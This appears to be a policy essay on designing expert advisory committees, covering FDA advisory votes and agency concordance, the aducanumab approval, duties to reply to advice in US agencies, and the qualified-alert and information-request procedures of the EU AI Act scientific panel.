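|---|---|
| One member | 70% |
| 11 members, always independent | 92% |
| 11 members who share one judgement a quarter of the time | 87% |
| 11 members who share one judgement half the time | 81% |
| Any number of members who share one judgement half the time | At most 85% |
| 11 members, always independent, each right only 65% of the time | 85% |

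Adding members does little to correct shared mistakes. If members all share one judgement half the time, the committee cannot be right more than 85 per cent of the time, however large it is. If the original 11 members share a judgement only a quarter of the time, they are right 87 per cent of the time. Individually weaker experts who judge independently also do better than stronger ones who often think alike (85 per cent against 81).

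The example also gives a reason to be wary of unanimity. In the committee whose members share one judgement half the time, nearly all unanimous votes come from those occasions, so they are right only about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for split votes. Real committees also agree because some cases are easy, so a regulator should not treat every unanimous vote as suspect, but it should ask whether members reached their answer independently.

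The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less reliable than a single member on questions that members tend to get wrong. If each of 11 independent members is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time. Members' motives matter too. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers members who want the committee to choose correctly but also care whether their own vote was right. In a large committee a single vote rarely decides the outcome, so members' concern for their own record can outweigh their concern for the committee's decision and make the group too cautious.

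### Choosing members who will not all make the same mistake

The usual advice is to appoint people with different training, and some evidence supports it. Chan and Markou found that discussions covered more ground when members came from a wider range of professions.

But different degrees do not guarantee different judgements. In Zuckerman's sample, physicians and scientists with doctorates each cast 73 per cent of their votes for approving drugs, consumer representatives 75 per cent, and members with both medical and scientific degrees 80 per cent. Most of the votes were unanimous, so members usually agreed on particular drugs as well as on average. They had all read the same papers from the company and the FDA, and heard the same presentations.

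Committee members should differ in the information they have as well as in their training. Two members could examine the raw results before reading the regulator's summary, and a third could look for evidence from outside the company. If 11 machine-learning researchers all trust the same published test, they could all miss the problems it fails to detect. It would help to replace some of them with a statistician, a security specialist and someone who has run different tests on the same kind of model.

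Members also differ in which mistake they fear more. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled how FDA committees learned and voted from 2007 to 2020. They estimated that seven of 15 committees would make the correct recommendation more than 80 per cent of the time, and that four would do so less than half the time. Those four had adequate information, but their members leaned so far towards approval or rejection that they did very well on products that should be approved and badly on those that should be rejected, or the reverse. No voting procedure will correct that, but publishing members' votes over several years would make it visible.

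### Whether to vote at all

Most FDA advisory committee members want to keep their votes. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members between January and July 2024, and 87 per cent rated the importance of voting on products five out of five. The federation also cites a survey of more than 400 current and former members by the consultancy 3D Communications, in which 95 per cent wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products. Thirty interviews are a small sample, and members may overrate the importance of their own votes, but the two sets of results agree closely.

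Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, thought votes were useful but not necessary at every meeting. According to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*, he wanted to move away from "gladiator votes" that reduce a meeting to a yes or no on one question. Peter Stein, who ran the agency's Office of New Drugs, said in Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform* that a vote was largely a way to draw out members' thinking. If discussion alone would do that, staff could skip the vote.

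Califf and Stein are right that much of a meeting's value comes from the discussion. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that cutting the time for questions would generally make recommendations much less accurate. But if the committee doesn't vote, the regulator can decide afterwards what the committee thought. When the FDA approved aducanumab, critics could point out that no adviser had voted for it. Without a vote, the agency could have quoted only the remarks that supported approval.

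The best solution is for the committee to vote when the regulator faces a definite decision, and to discuss without voting when it wants help with a method. FDA committees already tend to discuss trial design without voting. Members could also give a probability with each yes or no, so that the regulator could tell seven people who are 55 per cent sure from seven who are 95 per cent sure. One or two members could then write a page for each side, giving its reasons and any conditions, and every member could sign one of the pages. These pages would give the regulator much of what an ACRS letter offers without hiding how members were divided.

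### Secret ballots

FDA guidance rejects secret ballots, which might reduce any conformity that voting in turn encourages, because the agency thinks the public should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa add that a secret ballot can't hide how members voted when the result is unanimous, as it was in 17 of the 38 votes they examined from 2005 to 2007.

They also draw on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to explain when secrecy helps. Secrecy protects a voter whom someone else could reward or punish for their vote, but it makes no difference when the voter shares that party's interest. A shareholder, for example, gains from an approval whether or not anyone knows how they voted. The FDA and its critics mostly worry about shared interests, so open voting is the natural choice for them.

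An AI tester who depends on a company for access to its models is closer to Bentham's vulnerable voter. Even so, recusing that member would be better than hiding everyone's vote, because a secret ballot would prevent the public from checking whether members with ties to companies had voted differently from the rest.

### Open and closed meetings

Open proceedings let outsiders compare a committee's advice with the reasons for it. The FDA publishes a transcript of 300 to 500 pages about a month after each committee meeting, and nearly everything known about herding on its committees comes from those transcripts. The ACRS also publishes transcripts and certified minutes.

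People may be less frank when meetings are public. Chan and Markou cite psychological research showing that people hold back unusual ideas when they fear the judgement of colleagues or an audience. An expert may not want to ask a basic question in front of journalists and investors, or to voice a suspicion that later proves unfounded. In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission made much the same argument against publishing the ACRS's reports. The size of this effect is unclear, because the FDA studies compare ways of voting at public meetings rather than comparing public meetings with private ones.

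US law also allows a committee to close a session to protect trade secrets. A reactor company, for example, may have to show members details of its fuel that competitors would like to see. The committee can hear those details in private and hold the rest of the meeting in public. It should still publish its conclusion and as much of its reasoning as it can without revealing the secret.

The ACRS's work on the 2026 licensing rules went much further. For about six months, its subcommittees discussed the drafts with NRC staff in closed sessions. The full committee discussed the proposal at its meeting of 8 and 9 July and published a transcript. The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 16 July, and the ACRS sent its letter on 24 July.

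Closing the sessions was useful because the committee might not otherwise have seen the draft rules at all, given the limits on what the NRC can share publicly about them. Members could comment while the staff were still writing, when the text was easier to change. Staff may also have been more willing to admit which parts they were unsure about.

The public record begins near the end of the process. The committee's letter mentions the closed sessions in one sentence and does not list what changed because of them. It would look the same whether members had persuaded the staff to drop a dangerous provision or had abandoned a serious objection. Neither supporters nor critics can therefore show whether the committee made a difference or gave in.

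A regulator could keep most of the candour of private discussion by delaying publication. Members would discuss an early draft of a rule in private, while someone kept minutes of each substantial objection and the staff's answer. The regulator would publish those minutes on the day it proposed the rule, leaving out only trade secrets and security details. Knowing their objections would become public, members might still be a little more careful than in a wholly private discussion. The regulator could reduce that effect by naming members only for votes and formal objections, and leaving questions and passing doubts anonymous.

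## Making the regulator answer, and measuring whether advice is used

A regulator can usually ignore a committee's advice without giving a reason. Researchers know most about how often this happens at the FDA, because its committees vote and anyone can compare the votes with the agency's decisions. The FDA follows its advisers in roughly four out of five cases, or slightly more. But a regulator could agree with its advisers that often without ever changing its mind, so designers need a better measure of whether advice is used, as well as a rule requiring the regulator to respond to advice.

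### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, covered 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 that voted on a medical product. They picked one voting question from each meeting and checked whether the FDA had acted on the advice within a year. In 22 per cent of cases the agency departed from it, and three-quarters of those decisions were more restrictive than the committee had recommended. The counts in Brennan (2019), *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, give this breakdown:

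| Subject of the vote | Meetings | FDA more restrictive | FDA less restrictive | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New products | 271 | 48 | 8 | 21% |
| New uses of existing products | 78 | 13 | 1 | 18% |
| Safety measures | 27 | 1 | 12 | 48% |
| All | 376 | 62 | 21 | 22% |

In 73 of the 83 disagreements, the FDA did less than its advisers wanted, or did it later. Sixty-one of these were approvals that it refused or put off, which suggests that it was more cautious than its advisers. The other 12 came from the 27 safety meetings and suggest the opposite, because a year later the agency still had not taken a safety measure that the committee wanted, such as a new warning on the label.

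Committees also give favourable recommendations much more often than unfavourable ones, so the FDA has more chances to be stricter than its advisers than to be more lenient. According to MedCity News, the FDA departed from 23 per cent of favourable recommendations and 19 per cent of unfavourable ones, which is a small difference.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only drug committees, from 2010 to 2021, and tracks the FDA's decisions until 30 November 2022. The agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent. On new drugs, it followed 142 of 147 votes for approval but only 40 of 60 votes against, eventually approving the drug in the other 20 cases. Most of the apparent contradiction with the earlier study comes from how long the researchers tracked the FDA's decisions.

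| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed, one year later | FDA agreed, by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. A company can bring a rejected drug back with better data, whereas an approved drug seldom loses its approval. So the longer researchers wait, the more often the FDA appears to have followed favourable votes and the less often it appears to have followed unfavourable ones. Half of the approvals that followed an unfavourable vote took 700 days or more. Many of these decisions may have been right on the new evidence, but the FDA usually did not reconvene the committee to review it.

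Waiting longer would also change the earlier result, because 29 of the 48 new products that the FDA held back against advice later won approval. Counting those as agreement would cut the disagreements from 83 to 54 and the disagreement rate to 14 per cent, close to the 12 per cent that Daval and colleagues found. This adjustment is rough because it ignores products that the agency approved late against its advisers' wishes.

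Genevieve Kanter, whose commentary Craven reports, thought the 2022 figures showed an agency "looking for reasons to approve drugs". The one-year figures support her argument much less, because by then the FDA had followed votes for and against approval about equally often.

The treatment of tied votes also affects the agreement rate. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found agreement at 75 of 88 drug meetings, or 85 per cent. They counted three ties as disagreements; excluding them would raise the figure to 88 per cent. A regulator that publishes an agreement rate should state how long it waited and how it counted ties.

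The FDA departed from advice more often when the committee was divided. Zhang and colleagues found no such link with media coverage, members' conflicts of interest or the people who spoke at the public hearing. Officials may give more weight to a wide voting margin, but committees also divide on hard cases, where a regulator is more likely to reach a different view anyway.

No comparable count seems to exist for the ACRS, the reactor committee. It would be harder to produce, because an ACRS letter can contain a dozen separate points and no vote. But a researcher could pair the letters with the NRC staff's published replies and mark each recommendation as accepted, partly accepted or refused. The closest existing evidence is the Columbia University study of early site permits, which covered only six permits, too few to estimate a rate reliably.

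### Why a high agreement rate can hide a lack of influence

These studies measure concordance, the share of cases in which the regulator's decision matches the advice. A designer cares more about uptake, which is how much the advice changes what the regulator does.

Suppose a committee considers 100 cases. In 85 it agrees with the view the regulator's staff already hold. In the other 15 it disagrees, and the regulator changes its mind in five of those. Concordance is 90 per cent (85 + 5), but the advice changed only five decisions. The table below compares this regulator, in the first row, with two others.

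| Regulator | Committee agrees with staff | Committee disagrees and regulator changes its mind | Committee disagrees and regulator goes ahead | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 85 | 0 | 15 | 85% |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% |

Regulator B never takes its committee's advice into account, yet it scores 85 per cent. Regulator C scores lowest, although its committee changed four times as many decisions as regulator A's.

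Some agreement would also occur by chance. In the 207 votes on new drugs that Daval and colleagues studied, committees favoured 71 per cent of the drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78 per cent. An agency that chose its 78 per cent at random would still match the committees about 62 per cent of the time (0.71 × 0.78 for approvals, plus 0.29 × 0.22 for refusals). The actual rate was 88 per cent, so the votes and the decisions are clearly related. But the advisers and the agency's staff had read the same trial results, and that shared evidence could by itself produce much of the agreement.

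Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict its decisions well, or the agency may arrange the committee to favour the decision it wants. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, goes further and interprets the same data as evidence that the FDA uses committees for public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. That may be true of some cases, but we can't infer an agency's motives from counts of votes and approvals. The suspicion is old. An account from National Academies Press describes a subcommittee that told the FDA to stop asking for advice on "matters that have already been decided".

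Concordance can also understate influence. One FDA committee voted to defer a decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until the results of a trial came in. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the use. Daval and colleagues discuss this case among the discordant votes, although the agency had done much as its advisers asked. Conversely, if members vote yes with conditions that the FDA then fails to impose, the case still counts as agreement. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that her study would miss any hesitation members expressed along with their votes.

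To measure whether advice is used, a regulator has to record what it would have done without the committee. Before each meeting, the staff could write down the decision they favour, their main reasons and how sure they are. After the decision, someone outside the team would compare that note with the advice and the outcome, and list anything that changed, including conditions, warnings and requests for more tests. The FDA's reversal on the melanoma drug RP1 after its committee's vote is the kind of change to look for.

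Staff who want to look open-minded could record a view they don't hold, so the note should name the people responsible and go to the committee with the other papers. The measure would still miss the committee's influence when staff or companies fix a weakness because they expect the committee to ask about it. In those cases, the record will show early agreement and no change. A low uptake figure is therefore a reason to read the files, but a poor basis for abolishing a committee. Interviewing staff about what they had corrected in advance would reveal some of this influence.

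### Aducanumab

The best-known case of rejected advice concerns aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, which clears a protein called amyloid from the brain. Biogen stopped both of its large trials in March 2019 after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. It then returned to the FDA with further analysis of the data, in which one of the trials looked successful.

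On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked its neurology advisers whether one successful trial could serve as the main evidence for approving the drug. Ten of the 11 voted no and one was uncertain, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees later spent 18 months investigating how the drug won approval anyway. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), documents at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year to July 2020. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing paper for the advisers. The FDA's statisticians had doubts about the data, and an internal review concluded that a joint paper was the wrong approach when FDA offices disagreed so much.

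In April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also reacted unfavourably to ordinary approval. Officials then turned to accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the amount of amyloid in the brain. After nine months on the ordinary route, the agency spent three weeks on this one and approved the drug on 7 June.

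The FDA had not asked its advisers about accelerated approval, and Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the agency had told them it was not considering that route. Officials told the House investigators that they had since seen data from several drug programmes that were not available when the committee met.

In a narrow sense, the FDA and its advisers answered different questions. The advisers doubted that the drug slowed patients' decline, while the FDA decided that removing amyloid probably would. But outside neurologists could have helped with that second judgement, and the FDA had two months between the council's meeting and the approval to consult them. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* describes review documents in which staff made an extensive effort to counter the committee members' criticisms. The FDA released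 these documents after the approval, too late for any member to reply before the decision.

Three members resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He also co-authored the Daval study, so it may not be impartial, but anyone can check its counts against public records.

The FDA could overrule its advisers, but hospitals and insurers could judge the same evidence for themselves. Several large medical centres, some insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to add the drug to the lists of medicines they use or cover. Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year and halved it from January 2022. The company had once estimated that sales would peak at $18 billion a year, but in 2021 it took in $3 million. It expected Medicare to cover more than 85 per cent of its target patients, but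 in April 2022 Medicare limited payment to people in approved studies. Biogen took the drug off the market in 2024, citing financial concerns, according to an update to Gutis (2020), *Aducanumab Setback*.

None of this proves that the drug did not work. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that a related drug, lecanemab, had slowed patients' decline in a trial with 1,795 participants. That result gives some support to the FDA's reasoning about amyloid, but the agency still lost the confidence of many of the people who had to prescribe or pay for the earlier drug.

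Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the cancer drug selinexor in 2019. The advisers voted 8 to 5 to wait for a later trial, but the FDA approved the drug using confidential early data from that trial. In both cases the agency relied on evidence that its committee had not seen. A regulator can reasonably change its mind when new data arrive, but it should then send the data to the members and give them a short time to respond.

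### From no reply to reasons that a court can check

The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not require an agency to respond to its own committee's advice. But the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* cites a 3D Communications survey in which 94 per cent of committee members wanted the FDA to develop a process for explaining decisions that go against advice.

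Stronger arrangements exist elsewhere in the US government, and they differ mainly in who can do something about a missing or poor reply.

| Duty | Example | Who can act on a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The default under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | Nobody in particular |
| A published reply | NRC staff answering an ACRS letter | The NRC's commissioners |
| A published reply by a deadline | The energy secretary answering the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Congress |
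| Reasons for any departure | The EPA answering CASAC on air-quality standards | The courts |

### What CASAC's advice is worth in court

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain why when it rejects a recommendation from CASAC, its clean-air committee. A court considered this requirement after the agency revised its limits on fine particles, which come mostly from burning fuel and can damage the heart and lungs. In 2006 the EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre but left the annual limit at 15. CASAC had recommended an annual limit of 13 or 14.

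The EPA and CASAC disagreed about which studies to use for the annual limit. The EPA used only studies of long-term exposure, while CASAC and the agency's own staff also used three studies of short-term exposure, from Phoenix, eight Canadian cities and Santa Clara County in California. All three had found harm in places where the yearly average was below 15. CASAC added that some cities had fairly high pollution all year but would rarely exceed 35 on any day, so the new daily limit would do little for their residents.

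The EPA replied that it did not dispute the findings but believed it "more appropriate" to use short-term studies for the daily limit. Several states and environmental groups sued. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the agency had failed to explain adequately why it rejected CASAC's advice. The court told the EPA to reconsider the annual limit and the separate limits meant to protect visibility, which CASAC had also criticised.

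The judges refused to consider a better scientific argument that the EPA's lawyers offered in their brief, because the agency had not made it when it issued the rule. They also refused to read a letter that CASAC sent shortly after the administrator had signed the rule. Under a similar duty, a regulator has to give its real reasons when it makes a decision, and a committee has to raise its objections before then.

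The duty works more slowly and is weaker than the result suggests. The ruling came 28 months after the EPA published the rule, and it required the agency to reconsider but did not specify a limit. Somebody also had to be willing to sue. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) points out that the court repeatedly stressed that EPA staff and CASAC agreed. A committee that disagrees with both the staff and the head of the agency might not do as well.

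### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The most detailed duty to reply to advice in US law applies to the Energy Department, which runs about 100 facilities for making nuclear weapons and dealing with their waste. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the energy secretary on safety there. The board is a small agency rather than a part-time committee, with about 110 staff and five seats for members appointed by the President. It cannot make rules or fine anyone, but *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a 2025 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the law makes the board's advice hard to dismiss.

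The procedure appears in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023):

1. The board sends the secretary a draft with its supporting data, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board publishes its final recommendation, together with any related letters from the secretary, and invites public comment.
3. Within 45 days, the secretary publishes a reply that accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part. The board can allow up to 45 more days.
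4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board reaffirms or revises its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
5. For anything accepted, the secretary has 90 days to produce a plan and normally a year to carry it out. If the work takes longer, the secretary must explain the delay to Congress.

When the board sees an imminent or severe threat, it skips the first four steps and sends its recommendation to the President as well as the secretary. The President then decides.

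The secretary keeps the final decision, but if the board persists, must decide a second time and publish reasons. The draft stage also lets the department correct factual mistakes before the board commits itself in public. Because the secretary's letters are published later, officials cannot easily use this stage to apply pressure in secret.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's archived *Recommendations* page lists 50 sets containing 227 specific recommendations. The board now rarely uses the full procedure, and GAO dates its most recent recommendation to January 2024. In fiscal year 2024 it sent the Department of Energy 20 letters about safety problems, 10 of which required a report in return. It seems sensible for any committee to reserve the full procedure for the most serious matters and use letters for the rest.

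The department has sometimes rejected the board's advice. *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety* (Leone, 2019) describes one such case, which concerned protecting people from fires and explosions at a South Carolina plant that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The discussion continued after the rejection, and the board later asked for a yearly report on safety improvements at the plant.

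The arrangement largely stopped working in 2026. In a July letter to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported the worst access problems in its history. Over six months, the department had explicitly refused eight requests for information and met none of the commitments then due under its plans to carry out the board's recommendations. The yearly report on the tritium plant, due in April, had not arrived. The secretary had not answered a letter asking how the department would fix this.

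The board also lacked a quorum. It needs three members, but GAO found only two in August 2025, one of whom had a term ending that October, and the July letter carries only one member's name. By the board's account, the department had cooperated fully for most of the previous three decades. Statutory deadlines seem to work while both sides want the relationship to last, or while Congress is ready to step in. The board can report a missed deadline but cannot penalise the department for it.

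### Would a strong duty to reply put the advisers in charge?

Opponents of strong reply duties worry that such duties effectively let unelected advisers make decisions. If a regulator can accept advice in a sentence but must write fifty pages and risk a lawsuit to reject it, busy officials will tend to accept it. Parliament or Congress can question the head of the agency about the result, but the committee members who effectively chose it will have returned to their universities.

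The worry is greater because few regulatory decisions concern evidence alone. CASAC can estimate how many illnesses a given level of pollution is likely to cause, but the margin of safety the public should have is partly a political judgement, which the Clean Air Act leaves to the EPA's administrator. The subcommittee that criticised the FDA for seeking advice on settled matters also deplored the agency's "undue reliance" on committees and wanted it to depend mainly on its own staff.

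A duty to reply could also discourage a regulator from seeking advice. The FDA sharply reduced its drug committee meetings after 2012 even though it had no duty to answer each recommendation. If every meeting had created months of paperwork, it might have held even fewer. A strong duty to reply therefore works best where the law already requires the regulator to consult.

Advisers do not appear to have taken over regulators' decisions, though. The EPA rejected CASAC's advice in 2006 even though it had to explain why, and the court accepted that the agency could reject the advice again if it gave better reasons. The Energy Department rejected the tritium recommendation. The FDA has no comparable duty, yet it agrees with its committees most of the time, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a reply rule has constrained a regulator.

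In the particle case, the judges arguably decided more than the advisers did. They promised the EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data, but they also reviewed two studies of children's lungs and concluded that the agency had dismissed them too hastily. CASAC had not mentioned one of those studies, and several states relied on it in court. A legislature that worries about unaccountable people making decisions should pay at least as much attention to what it lets the courts review as to what it lets advisers do.

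Careful drafting can deal with much of the objection. Only numbered recommendations that a majority of members adopt should require a formal answer, so that one persistent member cannot tie up the staff. For each recommendation it rejects, the regulator should state whether it disputes a factual finding or weighs the consequences differently. It should give evidence for a factual dispute, but it need only state a difference over values openly, so that the public can judge it at the next election. The EPA's reply on the particle studies would have failed this test, because the agency accepted the facts and gave no real reason for setting them aside.

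The regulator should publish its answer before or with its decision, and the committee should have one chance to respond, but no veto. In an emergency, the regulator could act first and answer within a month. Courts could check whether the regulator has answered and addressed the committee's main reason, but leave the scientific judgement to the regulator. This rule would have made the FDA put its argument about amyloid to the neurologists before approving aducanumab, though it would not have stopped the approval. Doctors and insurers could then have read the neurologists' response along with the approval.

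## A worked example: the EU AI Act scientific panel

If members of the EU scientific panel suspect that an AI model is dangerous, they can start a formal warning without a request from the regulator. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do, but no rule clearly requires it to explain a decision to do nothing. The Commission also controls much of what members need to prepare a convincing warning, including their pay and access to company documents.

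### What the panel does

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, a copy of the AI Act's provision on the panel, lists these tasks:

- warning the AI Office about possible systemic risks from general-purpose models
- helping to develop methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks
- advising on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and on how to classify other models and systems
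- contributing to tools and templates
- supporting national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act's rules on AI systems, when they ask for help
- supporting the AI Office when one country's authority objects to another's action against an AI system

Nothing on the list requires the AI Office to consult the panel before making a decision, so referral is discretionary, as it is for most FDA committees. The only exception is in the European Commission's regulation on the panel: if a warning from the panel leads the AI Office to act, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on that action. The panel is therefore guaranteed a role only in cases it raised itself.

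Model evaluations would be a natural subject for compulsory referral to the panel. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text of the Act, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It does not have to consult the panel, although choosing a good test is mostly a scientific question. Classification is another candidate, because if referral were compulsory, a court could check whether the Commission had sought the panel's advice, much as a court checked for committee advice in the US vaccine case.

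National authorities must send their requests through the AI Office, which decides within two weeks whether each request is necessary and proportionate, given the panel's capacity. Some rationing is reasonable when 30 countries share 60 part-time experts. But an authority that thinks the AI Office has misjudged something needs the AI Office's permission to get the panel's opinion.

### How a qualified alert works

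A qualified alert goes through these steps:

1. **Members start work.** They may decide at any time to prepare an alert. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to lead the task, but does not have to.
2. **They identify a ground.** *Article 90* in the European Commission's text allows an alert if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.
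3. **They write the alert.** It has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the company. Members can include information they have gathered themselves.
4. **The panel votes.** The alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 on a full panel of 60.
5. **The AI Office reviews it.** It has two weeks from receiving a complete alert.
6. **The AI Office acts or closes the alert.** It can ask the company for information, evaluate the model or call for corrective measures, which are its powers under Articles 91 to 93. Before taking any of these steps it informs the AI Board. If it takes none of them, it must close the alert.

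The low standard of proof in step 2 suits a warning system. Members need grounds for suspicion, and the AI Office has the powers to find out whether they are right. An alert about classification could be fairly simple, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Members might need only a good estimate of how many operations the training used.

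An alert is harder to pass than it would be under a simple majority of votes cast, because not voting or being recused has the same effect as voting no. If all 60 members vote and 60 per cent are in favour, the alert passes with 36 votes. If only 50 vote and the same percentage are in favour, it gets 30 votes and fails.

The panel's rules of procedure could make this easier or harder. The regulation requires them to cover voting, "including through silence procedure". Under a silence procedure, a proposal passes unless enough members object by a deadline. If the panel could use this for alerts, the ten members who failed to answer would in effect count as supporters. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the requirement for a decision by a majority of members. The secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, has to agree to the rules, so the AI Office has some influence over how difficult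 it is for the panel to send it an alert.

The AI Office can also extend the two-week deadline by asking for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then does not count as complete until the information arrives. If the AI Office asks on day 13 and members take three weeks to reply, the reply arrives on day 34 and the AI Office has until day 48 to decide. The regulation does not limit how many times it can ask for more information.

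Even so, two weeks is fast by the standards of older committees. The US energy secretary has 45 days to answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and the FDA has no deadline for answering its advisers.

The AI Office can ask a company for documents or test a model for systemic risk without an alert, so an alert gives it no new powers. But Article 92 names a qualified alert as a particular reason for investigating such risks, so an alert would probably help the Commission defend an evaluation against a company that called it arbitrary. An alert about classification can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company's extra duties then include assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattacks.

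The panel can use an alert to make the AI Office consider a danger, but cannot make it investigate. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. *Recital 163* in the European Commission's text suggests a stronger effect, referring to alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties.

### What happens to a closed alert

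The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for two other kinds of refusal, but not for closing an alert.

| AI Office's decision | Must it give reasons? | Must it report the decision to the AI Board? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a national authority's request for the panel's help | Yes, to the authority | No rule |
| Refusing the panel's request for company information | Yes, to the panel | Yes, in regular reports |
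| Closing a qualified alert | No rule | No rule |

The alert system must include a function for closing alerts, so panel members would presumably learn that the AI Office had closed theirs, but they might not learn why. EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their legal acts, and a lawyer could argue that closing an alert is a legal act. Nobody has tested that argument, and a panel of part-time advisers is not well placed to bring the case.

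The public might not hear about the alert. The secretariat has to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", apart from business secrets and material that touches the Union's strategic interests. An alert is probably neither an opinion nor a recommendation. The regulation deals with alerts in a separate chapter, and a version of the European Commission's call for applicants refers to "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" as if they were separate. But the publication duty could also cover alerts, because warning the AI Office is one of the panel's ordinary tasks and the regulation says in general terms that the panel should work transparently. A journalist could request a closed alert under the EU's law on access to documents, but that law has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

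Publishing an alert on the day it arrives could reveal a weakness that attackers could use or, if the alert is mistaken, badly damage a company. The regulation's preamble gives the possible effects on the company as the reason for requiring a majority. These concerns could justify a delay or some redactions, but they do not explain why the AI Office should be able to withhold its reasons from the panel, whose members have all signed declarations of confidentiality.

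The alert procedure imposes a weaker duty to reply than the American rules for the nuclear safety board and the EPA's clean-air committee, which require the government to give reasons for rejecting advice. The EU panel gets a quick decision but no further exchange about that alert. It could send another alert with better evidence, but that would need another 31 votes.

Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from evaluating the system. If the panel sent five alerts in its first term and the AI Office closed four, a researcher could not tell whether the panel was too quick to send alerts or the AI Office too quick to close them, and might not even know the alerts had existed.

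### How the panel gets information from a company

Suppose the Commission has appointed a rapporteur to advise on whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. She wants to see the developer's unpublished test results.

She first needs permission from a third of the panel (20 members). Her request must name her and her contributors and state its purpose. It must also show that she cannot do the task without the information and is asking for no more than she needs.

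The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it can prepare a decision for the Commission. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text, the Commission "may" send the company a request for information with a deadline. The company must answer, and the Commission can fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

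The rapporteur still has to promise to use the material only for her task and explain how she will protect it. The AI Office can refuse her access at this point if it foresees a security risk. If it grants access, only she and her contributors can see the material, and their access expires unless she obtains an extension.

The threshold of 20 seems well chosen. It prevents a single member from demanding a company's confidential information, but it is 11 votes lower than the threshold for an alert, so a minority can find out whether a suspicion is justified before asking the majority to act on it. FDA advisers have no comparable way to obtain documents that the agency has not sent them. The SAB can see the science behind certain proposed EPA rules without requesting it, but this includes only the agency's own material, whereas the EU procedure covers documents that only the company has.

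The test of necessity is too strict. The regulation requires the rapporteur to show that a refusal "will prevent" her from carrying out her task. She could nearly always write some kind of opinion from published research, so an unsympathetic official could say that nothing was preventing her. She may also find it hard to explain which documents she needs when she has not seen what the company has. A better test would be whether the information is likely to make a real difference to the advice.

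Members who start an alert themselves have a harder time getting company information, because only an appointed rapporteur can ask for it and the Commission does not have to appoint one for work it did not request. The circulated call mentions rapporteurs for qualified alerts, so the Commission probably intends to appoint them at least sometimes. If it declined, members would have to rely on published evidence, their own tests of models they can use, and what people volunteered.

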